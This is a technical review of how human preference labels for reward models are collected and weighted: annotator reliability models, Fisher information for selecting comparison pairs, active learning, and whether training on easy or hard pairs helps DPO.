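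Paying a bonus for passing makes the test less informative. Annotators who know about the bonus can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass, so their results stay close to the cut-off however long the test is. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the outcome then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ questions, rather than exponentially, as one would expect from ordinary statistics. At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

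If golden questions make up a tenth of each batch, a tenth of the annotators' pay goes to comparisons that provide no new preferences. Because the answers to these questions are so obvious, they mainly detect inattentive annotators.

### Correcting for severe raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a rater model from educational testing to OpenAI's summarisation data. In that data, 15 people rated news summaries from 19 sources on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, producing 6,312 sets of ratings. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement (weighted kappa) was between 0.31 and 0.50. The model estimates how severe each rater is and how much they keep to the middle of the scale, and adjusts its estimates of summary quality for both.

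In the raw ratings, the best AI system was T5, which had learned from human-written summaries. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually severe raters had scored one of those two systems. The new ranking is tentative. The researchers could not estimate one model covering all 19 sources, so they fit the model separately for each source, and separate fits need not share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept.

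Rater severity matters less for preference pairs. A rater who scores everything a point lower lowers both responses equally, so the winner stays the same. Correcting for severity is useful when someone builds pairs from ratings by different people, because a lenient rater could then make the worse response look better.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows the same thing with a reward model trained on PRISM. He estimated a scale and an offset for each of 1,394 participants and used them to convert the model's scores into that person's ratings. People with few ratings give unstable estimates, so he pulled each estimate towards the average, keeping a share

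$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

of person $j$'s own value. Here $\tau^2$ is how much people really vary, and $V_j$ is the sampling error in that person's estimate. The typical error in predicting a rating fell by 8.58%. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, as it should, since stretching or shifting one person's scale does not change the order of their scores.

### AI judges as respondents

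The simplest model in this family works best when the correct answers are known and many respondents answer the same items. JudgeBench meets both conditions. It tests whether an AI judge picks the correct response in pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page reports a Rasch analysis of 2,897 answers from 19 AI judges on 350 items. The lab fitted the judges' abilities and the items' difficulties to 80% of the answers, then predicted the rest.

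The test AUC was 0.747, which means that for a randomly drawn pair of held-out answers, one correct and one incorrect, the model gives the correct one the higher predicted chance of being correct about three times in four. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC on the answers used for fitting was 0.858. Some of the drop is expected because each item has only about eight answers, so its difficulty estimate is rough. The AUC also does not show how much of the model's performance comes from the difficulty estimates and how much from the judges' average accuracy.

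So even with an answer key, one number per judge and one per item leave much unexplained. The difficulties also describe what AI judges find hard, which may not match what people find hard. For example, all 19 judges could miss a subtle coding error that a programmer would easily spot by running the code.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use an annotator model's estimates to train an LLM. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), gives each annotator a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix with three possible true labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO drops the pairs it classes as ties, infers a label for the rest, and gives more weight in the DPO loss to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

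They tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. An automatic judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's. RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons, and the win rate on the harder Arena-Hard test in 10. For example, with DPO on MultiPref, the Llama model's win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard.

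It is doubtful that these gains came from knowing which annotators were reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Most of the improvement came from this labelling step, since the Llama model still reached 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without the extra weighting. Huang, Zong and colleagues also tried dropping labels that annotators had marked as unsure. This helped less, but it removed only 4% of labels. A fairer control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, using only the closeness of the vote.

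HelpSteer2 adds to the doubt, because it has no annotator identities. The researchers used each label's position in the list instead, so "annotator 3" is a mixture of the people whose labels were listed in that position. A reliability score for that mixture is almost useless for judging any one person. Yet with DPO, the Llama model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 was about the same using HelpSteer2 (3.0 points) as using MultiPref (2.8 points).

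The paper also states that its "reliability scores account for the difficulty of comparison tasks", so that someone with many ambiguous pairs is not penalised unfairly. The formula does not support this, because Dawid and Skene's matrices do not account for how close the two responses in a pair are. Even if RGPO identifies the better response every time, an average annotator will be right on 95% of pairs at a gap of 3 and 73% at a gap of 1, and the matrix attributes the whole difference to the annotator.

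The tie class helps a little because it removes some of the closest pairs from that comparison, but an annotator who picks a side on such a pair then counts as wrong. The final score is the average of three accuracies, one for each possible true label, so an annotator who never answers "tie" can score at most 0.67, even with no errors on clear pairs. The average score on MultiPref was 0.65. The claim can hold only when RGPO recognises a pair as a tie and the annotator also calls it a tie.

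Huang, Zong and colleagues traced the lowest scores on MultiPref, those below 0.4, mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. Pulling uncertain scores towards the average, as Raj does, would reduce that problem but not the problem with near-ties.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have estimated both the difficulty of each preference pair and the reliability of each annotator, and then trained a reward model on the result. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) came closest in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model on 42,306 pairs from PRISM while estimating a "rationality" that multiplies the reward gap. This rationality depends on an annotator's profile, such as age, religion and location, so two annotators with the same profile always get the same value.

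| Study | Difficulty of a pair | Reliability of an annotator | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lu and Sun | Gap in the reward model's scores | One value per demographic profile | A reward model |
| Shejole and colleagues | Gap between fitted item scores | One value per worker | Nothing; it ranks faces and passages |
| Huang, Zong and colleagues | Tie or no tie | A confusion matrix per annotator | A language model, with DPO |
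| Raj | Not estimated | A scale and an offset per person | A correction to a finished reward model |

PRISM also poses problems for Liu, Lu and Sun's approach. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the responses to them, so generally no two people judged the same pair, and the reward model has to estimate the gap in reward between the responses in every pair. Older people may well ask different questions from younger ones, which would violate the researchers' assumption that a person's profile is unrelated to the pairs they judge. If older people's questions tend to produce clearer winners, and the reward model misses part of that difference, older participants will look more rational than they are.

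### When a minority view looks like an error

A model with one reward per response can misclassify steady disagreement with the majority as unreliability. Suppose members of a small religious group agree with everyone else on 40% of pairs and firmly disagree on the other 60%. If the reward gaps are similar across all pairs, the model used by Shejole and colleagues would give these members a negative sensitivity, which classifies them as adversarial. It would then treat all their labels as reversed, including those for the pairs on which everyone agrees.

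The PRISM results show how such a judgment could be applied to whole groups. Liu, Lu and Sun report higher rationality for people aged 55–64 (a coefficient of 0.28) and for people in the United States (0.16), each relative to a baseline group, and slightly lower rationality for people whose religion fell under "other" (−0.035). They interpret the coefficients as differences in how reliable people's judgments are, but the coefficients are equally consistent with a single reward function that matches some groups' tastes better than others'.

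The standard check for this in educational testing is called differential item functioning. The analyst matches people from two groups who have the same overall score, then looks for items on which their answers still differ. A pair about prayer, for example, might divide religious and secular annotators who agree on everything else. The analyst can then set that pair aside or give each group its own reward gap for it, so that the disagreement doesn't lower any annotator's estimated reliability.

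The check needs far more labels per pair than preference datasets contain. Detecting a difference between 70% and 50% support for a response, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 93 people from each group per pair, while MultiPref has four labels per pair. The matching also relies on most items working the same way for everyone. If two groups disagree about most pairs, the overall score is biased against the smaller group. The analyst must also know which groups to compare. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, explained how PRISM participants used the rating scale. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Differences in values may follow demographics more closely than scale habits do, but this result is a reason not to assume that.

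Another reply is to give annotators the same comparison twice and check whether their choices match, which requires no group labels or majority view. An annotator who firmly holds a minority view will make the same choice a week later, whereas a careless one often will not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* likewise treats stability as evidence of a real preference.

But someone who always picks the longer response is also perfectly consistent, and so is someone who misreads the instructions the same way both times. Consistency also depends on difficulty. An annotator of average sensitivity repeats their choice 91% of the time at a gap of 3 but only 51% of the time at a gap of 0.2, so a raw consistency score would penalise whoever received the near-ties. Even a fair score would only keep the minority's labels in the dataset. A reward model with one score per response would still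 rank the majority's choice higher, or score the two responses almost equally where both camps see a clear winner.

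## Which comparisons tell a reward model the most?

A project with a fixed labelling budget has to choose which pairs to send to annotators. Statisticians compare these choices using Fisher information, which measures how much, on average, one observation narrows down an unknown number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label carries the most information about the reward gap when the two responses are tied, even though labels are least reliable there. But a reward model has to learn much more than one gap, and this changes which pairs are worth labelling.

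### The information in one label

Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between A and B, and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that an annotator prefers A. Write the label as $y = 1$ for A and $y = 0$ for B. Its log-probability is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and the slope of that expression with respect to $\Delta$ is $y - p$. Fisher information is the average square of the slope:

$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

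The information $I(\Delta)$ from one label is 0.25 at a tie, 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. With $n$ independent labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(\Delta)}$. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 100 labels at a tie, about 127 at a gap of 1 and about 550 at a gap of 3. When the gap is 3, nearly every label favours A, and the labels would look much the same if the gap were 4. At a tie, widening the gap by 1 moves the split from 50–50 to 73–27, which is easy to notice.

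Computerised adaptive tests in education use the same result. In the Rasch model, the information an answer gives about a person's ability is also $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. This information is largest when the question's difficulty equals the person's ability. The test therefore gives a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake, until it settles on questions the person gets right about half the time.

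The equivalent for a reward model is to collect labels for the pairs it currently scores as nearly equal. Using a model to select its own training examples is called active learning, and this selection rule is called uncertainty sampling.

### From one gap to many responses

Knowing the gap in one pair is of little use by itself, because a reward model must score responses that nobody has labelled. It does this by computing features of a response, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose there is only one feature, with weight $w$, and its value differs by $x$ between the two responses. The gap is then $wx$, and the information about the weight is

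$$I(w) = x^2\,p(1-p)$$

The table uses a weight of 1, so the feature difference equals the reward gap.

| Feature difference | Better response wins | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.166 |

If two responses have the same feature value, annotators will split evenly whatever the weight is, so their labels give no information about the weight. The most informative pair has a reward gap of about 2.4, where annotators prefer the better response about 92% of the time. This gap is the same for any weight, but the feature difference that produces it changes.

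Beyond that point the outcome becomes too predictable. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

### Ties between very different responses

Real responses differ in many features at once. If $x_i$ is the list of feature differences in pair $i$, the information from a set of pairs is a matrix:

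$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$$

A tied pair can now be informative. Suppose one explanation of a drug's side effects scores 2 points higher for completeness, while another scores 2 points higher for clarity, and both features have a weight of 1. The gap is zero, so annotators split evenly. If completeness mattered slightly more than clarity, annotators would choose the first explanation more often, so a reward model can learn from the labels how people trade one quality against the other.

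If the weight of clarity is already known, each label gives $2^2 \times 0.25 = 1$ unit of information about the weight of completeness, more than twice the maximum in the table. The same label gives no information about whether both weights should be higher, because raising them equally leaves the gap at zero.

Near-ties therefore include some of the most and least informative pairs. Two birthday messages that differ by a few words are nearly tied because they are almost the same, so a label on them is nearly useless for learning weights. Two explanations with opposite strengths can be tied because their differences cancel out, and a label on them helps show how much each strength matters. For given feature differences, a label is most informative when the overall gap is zero, but the gap alone does not show how large those differences are.

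One way to take both into account is D-optimal design, which chooses the set of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. This reduces the uncertainty about all the weights together. A hundred pairs that each trade completeness against clarity would score badly, because they leave every other weight unknown.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built an artificial test in which uncertainty sampling fails for this reason. It had 60 pairs with wide gaps and varied features, and 40 with small gaps. The two responses in each small-gap pair had only slightly different features, and the difference always lay along nearly the same line. By the formula above, a label on a small-gap pair carried only about 2–3% as much information about the weights as a label on a wide-gap pair. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting the small-gap pairs, and it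 identified the better response with confidence in far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice.

### Random errors and shared biases

Annotator noise might seem to be a reason to avoid near-ties, but the effect depends on the kind of noise. If annotators answer a share $\rho$ of pairs at random, the chance of preferring A becomes $\tilde p = (1-\rho)p + \rho/2$, and the information about the gap is

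$$I(\Delta) = \frac{\big[(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)\big]^2}{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}$$

With 20% random answers, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.16 at a tie, from 0.197 to 0.115 at a gap of 1, and from 0.045 to 0.011 at a gap of 3. This makes a tie about 15 times as informative as a gap of 3, up from about 5.5 times. At a gap of 3, about 14 labels in 100 now favour the worse response, and 10 of those come from random answers. The other 4 or so would have helped reveal the size of the gap, but they can't be told apart from the random ones.

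When some answers are random, closer pairs are also better for learning a weight. In the one-feature example, the best gap shrinks from 2.4 to about 1.8, and the information at the best gap falls from 0.44 to 0.18. Random inattention is therefore a reason to collect more labels, but not to choose very wide gaps.

A bias that annotators share is a better reason to be wary of near-ties. In the earlier example, length added 0.5 to a response's appeal. On an exact tie, this raises the longer response's share of labels from 50% to 62%. If the longer response is also better by 3, its share rises only from 95% to 97%. A dataset of near-ties therefore contains many more labels that are due to length than a dataset of clearer preferences does.

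Fisher information does not reflect this problem, because it measures how precisely the labels determine an estimate, not whether the estimate is correct. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will give longer responses an extra 0.5. It will therefore rank a longer but worse response higher only when the true gap between the two responses is below 0.5.

The best pair also depends on who labels it. An annotator with sensitivity $a$ provides $a^2 p(1-p)$ units of information about the gap $\Delta$, where $p = \sigma(a\Delta)$. At a tie, an annotator with a sensitivity of 2 provides 1 unit, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 provides 0.06. At a gap of 3, the less sensitive annotator provides more, 0.037 units against 0.010, because the more sensitive one picks the better response almost every time. Such consistent choices establish the order but provide little information about the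 size of the gap. Near-ties should therefore go to the most sensitive annotators. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the annotator together.

### Hard for the model but easy for the person

Uncertainty sampling selects pairs for which the model cannot predict the preference, but people may find those pairs easy to judge. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) separated the model's uncertainty from the person's in a study of robots that learn what a user wants by showing two movements and asking which is better.

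Volume removal, a popular method at the time, chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. A robot unsure how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. An accurate answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice maximises the volume-removal score, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer.

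They proposed choosing the question with the largest information gain instead:

$$\text{gain} = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the user's answer and $\omega$ is a candidate reward function. The entropy $H$ of a choice between two options ranges from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both options are equally likely. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the user would be, averaged over the candidate reward functions.

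Suppose a reward model assigns equal probability to people wanting a formal reply and wanting a casual one. In one pair, the formal reply's reward is 3 higher if people want formality and 3 lower if they don't. The model predicts a 50–50 split, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the annotator's choice. Knowing which style people want would reduce that to 0.28 bits, because an annotator picks the better reply 95% of the time. The annotator's choice therefore provides an average of 0.72 bits of information about which style people want. If the rewards differed by only 0.2 in either direction, the model would still predict 50–50, but the choice would provide 0.007 bits, about a hundredth as much.

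Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with 15 people in simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

The people in these studies compared information gain only with volume removal. In simulations, information gain also led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions, but the simulated users followed the same choice model that the method assumes. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard for preference learning. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds an assumption about which features the person will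 attend to. This directs queries to pairs that differ on the features the robot still has to learn about.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Two answers from one language model to the same prompt are often similar, so comparing them may provide little information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of Sun and colleagues' *Rethinking Reward Modeling*, proposes comparing answers to different prompts. For example, an annotator would judge whether a reply to a question about tax answers it better than another reply answers a question about gardening.

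Comparing answers to different prompts can raise annotation quality, the overall share of correct labels, by widening the spread of reward gaps. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies among answers to a single prompt, the gaps are about 41% wider on average when comparing across prompts. In that case, if 67% of labels would be correct within prompts, about 73% would be correct across them. The paper proves that comparing across prompts never lowers annotation quality on average, provided that answer quality follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and accuracy rises ever more slowly as the gap widens.

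Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 40,000 simulated labels, six base models and two datasets. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, as measured by the quality of the response each one picked out of 500. They then varied the gaps between answers to the same prompt. When every pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, the reward model often failed to pick better responses than the base model gave on its own, and comparing across prompts helped a lot. Comparing across prompts made little difference when the pairs were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly drawn pairs had gaps nearly as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so the middle-ranked case is probably closer to ordinary practice.

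Shen and colleagues found that comparing answers across prompts helped every selection rule they tried, and helped uncertainty sampling most. This fits the feature formula, because two answers with nearly equal scores are less likely to be near-duplicates when they come from different prompts.

In both studies, a reward model supplied the labels by comparing its scores for the two answers. People have no such common scale for answers about tax and gardening, and their judgments might reflect which topic they find more interesting. Neither study tested whether people label comparisons across prompts as accurately as the theory assumes.

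Annotation quality also affects which kind of reward model works best. Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Standard Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, they got better results from a simpler classifier that learns to predict whether a response won or lost from that response alone. Human preference labels normally have error rates above 10%.

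### What active selection achieves in practice

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, again with simulated labels. They retrained a small reward model after each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels and checked how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt. D-optimal design was the most accurate and stable. It beat both uncertainty sampling and a rule that picks the pairs with the widest predicted gaps. It relies on features that capture what people care about, since it cannot select for differences that the features miss.

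Zhao and Jun set a different goal, which is to find the better response in every pair. Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

$$D(x) - |\hat\Delta(x)|$$

where $\hat\Delta(x)$ is the estimated gap and $D(x)$ is the margin of error around it. A pair with an estimated gap of 2 and a margin of 1.5 scores −0.5, because its order is already settled. A pair with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 scores 0.4 and gets a label first, although its gap is known more precisely.

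The savings can be large in theory. Suppose each of $d$ pairs depends on its own feature, and all have a gap of 1 except one with a small gap $\epsilon$. Spreading labels to reduce every margin of error takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

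Zhao and Jun's rule gave higher accuracy than five alternatives over 50 runs on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has human labels. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Early in training, a model's estimate of which pairs are close is poor, so variety matters more. Zhao and Jun trained only the final layer on top of a frozen language model, so the features stayed fixed as labels came in.

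A larger experiment favours pairs with wide gaps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used different rules to choose two of the answers, and asked a large language model to judge them. They trained a new reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO on each resulting dataset. The table shows the gains over the starting model, measured on RewardBench 2 for reward models and as the average of four tests for language models.

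| Rule | Pair it selects | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the least certain preference probability | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the widest plausible gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

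Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for DPO as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was no better than random selection for reward models, and comparing two strong answers was clearly worse. DeltaUCB was clearly better than random selection for both reward models and DPO.

The researchers attribute this to cleaner labels on pairs with wide gaps. But answers that differ a lot in quality probably also differ in more features, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. A wide gap may not be enough. DeltaQwen always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, yet it produced the worst reward model, possibly because a reward model can learn to recognise the two models' styles.

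Active selection may add little when training already draws on varied responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses to be compared. The selection rule chose the prompts on which the model's output was most varied, then the pairs with the widest implicit gaps. It gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did prevent some collapses in the oldest model, Gemma-2B. Under two of the judges, that model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks with random pairs and almost none with selected pairs. Because the rule favors wide gaps, the result is not evidence against selecting near-ties.

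Active selection has generally done better in simulations than with real annotators. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated users of assistive robots and chose each query by how much it was expected to reduce uncertainty about other comparisons that the model could not yet predict. This required fewer queries than choosing by information gain about a single comparison.

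*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also reports good results on most simulated robot tasks, where the movement with the higher total reward is always labeled as preferred, however small the difference. With labels from crowdworkers, no active method beat a version of itself that chose pairs at random. No method predicted those labels well, so the cause may be noisy or conflicting labels rather than the choice of pairs.

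## Do models learn more from easy pairs or hard ones?

Once preference pairs have been labelled, a team only has to decide which ones to train on. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the hardest pairs help. In several, a language model improved when training left out the hardest pairs, but in one, training on only the hardest tenth worked about as well as training on the whole dataset. The results conflict partly because "hard" in these studies can mean a near-tie, a wrong label or a clear pair that the model has not learned yet.

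### Leaving out the hardest half

Gao and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla dataset by validation loss, then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO. Each model made one pass through three versions of the data:

1. all the pairs in random order
2. all the pairs from easy to hard
3. only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or 60% of the Argilla data, in random order

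Leaving out the hard pairs helped all four models on both datasets. When the pairs ran from easy to hard, the win rate fell once training reached the difficult ones. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the overall win rate by 9.4%. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the improvement came mainly from selection rather than ordering. The researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the other two versions, which if anything favoured ordinary DPO.

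The paper reports that its final method, Selective DPO, achieves a raw win rate 9–16 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

| Test | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
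| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

The gains shrink after adjusting for length, because Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers. Gao and colleagues also chose the cut-off partly from results on the test prompts. They settled on 50% after the first experiment, which used the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts with a reward model as the judge, and they suggest that others tune the cut-off on AlpacaEval 2 as well. They did not use Arena-Hard to choose the cut-off, so the gains of 6.6 and 8.2 points on that benchmark are a safer estimate. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the ordinary DPO scores come from an earlier paper rather than the researchers' own training runs.

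### Too hard, or wrongly labelled?

Gao and colleagues believe that the hardest pairs exceed the model's ability. They first tried to rule out simpler explanations, using Mistral-7B and the Argilla data. Performance still dropped when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, mixed random pairs into every batch so that the model never trained on hard ones alone, or changed the learning rate.

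The reversal test is weak because it could succeed only if most of the labels in a group were wrong to begin with. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. A second test on UltraFeedback was more targeted, reversing only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM identified as mistakes. The length-adjusted win rate rose by 0.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 points for Llama-3-8B, far less than with Selective DPO. Unless ArmoRM missed most of the errors, wrong labels explain only a small part of the problem.

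The evidence for limited ability comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. The researchers trained each model ten times on the Argilla pairs, from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the win rate during training. The curve peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A larger model could therefore use more of the difficult pairs, although the test covers one model family and one small dataset, and the exact peaks depend on the fitted curve. In another run, a 7-billion-parameter model gained somewhat less when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs than when it ranked them itself, so a pair's difficulty depends partly on the model being trained.

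### Why a wide gap might help

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer a mathematical reason to prefer wide gaps. Suppose the better response wins with probability $p$ and the reward model's gap is $\Delta$. If many people labelled the pair, the average loss would be

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

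Most pairs have only one label. If it favours the better response, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which differs from the average by $(1-p)\Delta$. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the dataset and arrive at

$$\text{error} = \big[\operatorname{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The part in square brackets is small when $p$ is high and varies little from pair to pair, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent gaps.

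But the last step multiplies two averages as if $p$ and $\Delta$ were unrelated, even though $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ in the paper. Without that shortcut, the squared difference is zero at a tie, peaks at about 0.08 near a gap of 1.3 and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 3, which would make near-ties among the safest pairs.

The argument works better for updates than for losses. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is off by $1-p$, which is 0.5 at a tie and 0.05 at a gap of 3. The average square of $1-p$ equals the part in brackets. But some labels favour the worse response and push the update the other way, so these errors cancel over many pairs. Random errors on near-ties therefore make training noisier without biasing it.

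The experiment is more persuasive than the derivation, partly because it used human labels. Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the rewards it gave the two responses. They trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90% and used each one for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the resulting language models' answers with the responses that people had preferred.

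| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40%) |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

Picking the best subset on the test prompts inflates the results in the last column, but the random subsets had the same advantage. With DPO instead of a separate reward model, Llama-2's win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.6%.

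On held-out pairs, the reward models trained on pairs with wide gaps matched about as many human labels as the others did, but they assigned a higher probability to the preferred response. The filter therefore widened the gaps between the models' scores without improving their rankings.

Deng and colleagues give a second reason. Suppose the true gap is 1, but an error in judgment adds 2 to the gap for half of the labels and subtracts 2 for the other half. The better response then wins 95% of the time in one half and 27% in the other, for an average of 61%. Without the error, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 73%. A model that fits the 61% average learns a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. Errors of this kind shrink all the gaps the model learns towards zero.

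Selecting pairs with wide measured gaps has the opposite effect. Their labels are less likely to be wrong, and the widest measured gaps tend to be ones that an error has exaggerated. The two biases can offset each other, but not necessarily exactly.

### Near-ties are worse than average, contradicted labels much worse

Deng and colleagues also ran the most informative comparison of easy and hard pairs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 2,000 pairs, selected by either the outside gap or the implicit gap. For each type of gap, they tried the pairs with the most positive gaps, the gaps closest to zero, and the most negative gaps. A negative gap means that the scorer prefers the response that the label rejects. Two of the three datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and HH-RLHF, have human labels. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.

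| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Most positive outside gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Outside gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative outside gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Most positive implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
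| Both gaps combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Models trained on near-ties did worse than models trained on random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. Models trained on the pairs with the most negative gaps did worse by 15 to 57 points. A study that only compares "easy" pairs with "hard" ones can therefore attribute damage to near-ties when most of it comes from contradicted labels.

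Wide gaps were not always a safe choice. On the Reddit summaries, the pairs with the widest implicit gaps did much worse than random ones. Combining the two gaps avoided such failures. Deng and colleagues convert each gap into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then merge them:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so one low probability can push a pair down the ranking. In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the top 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs by this measure had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% when trained on all the pairs and 12.3% when trained on 6,000 random ones.

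The training curves also suggest that the hardest pairs are within the model's ability to learn. Loss fell as quickly on pairs with the most negative gaps as on those with the most positive gaps, but stayed high on near-ties. Validation loss ranks contradicted pairs, like those with the most negative gaps, as hardest. A model can evidently learn from them, but what it learns conflicts with the rest of the dataset.

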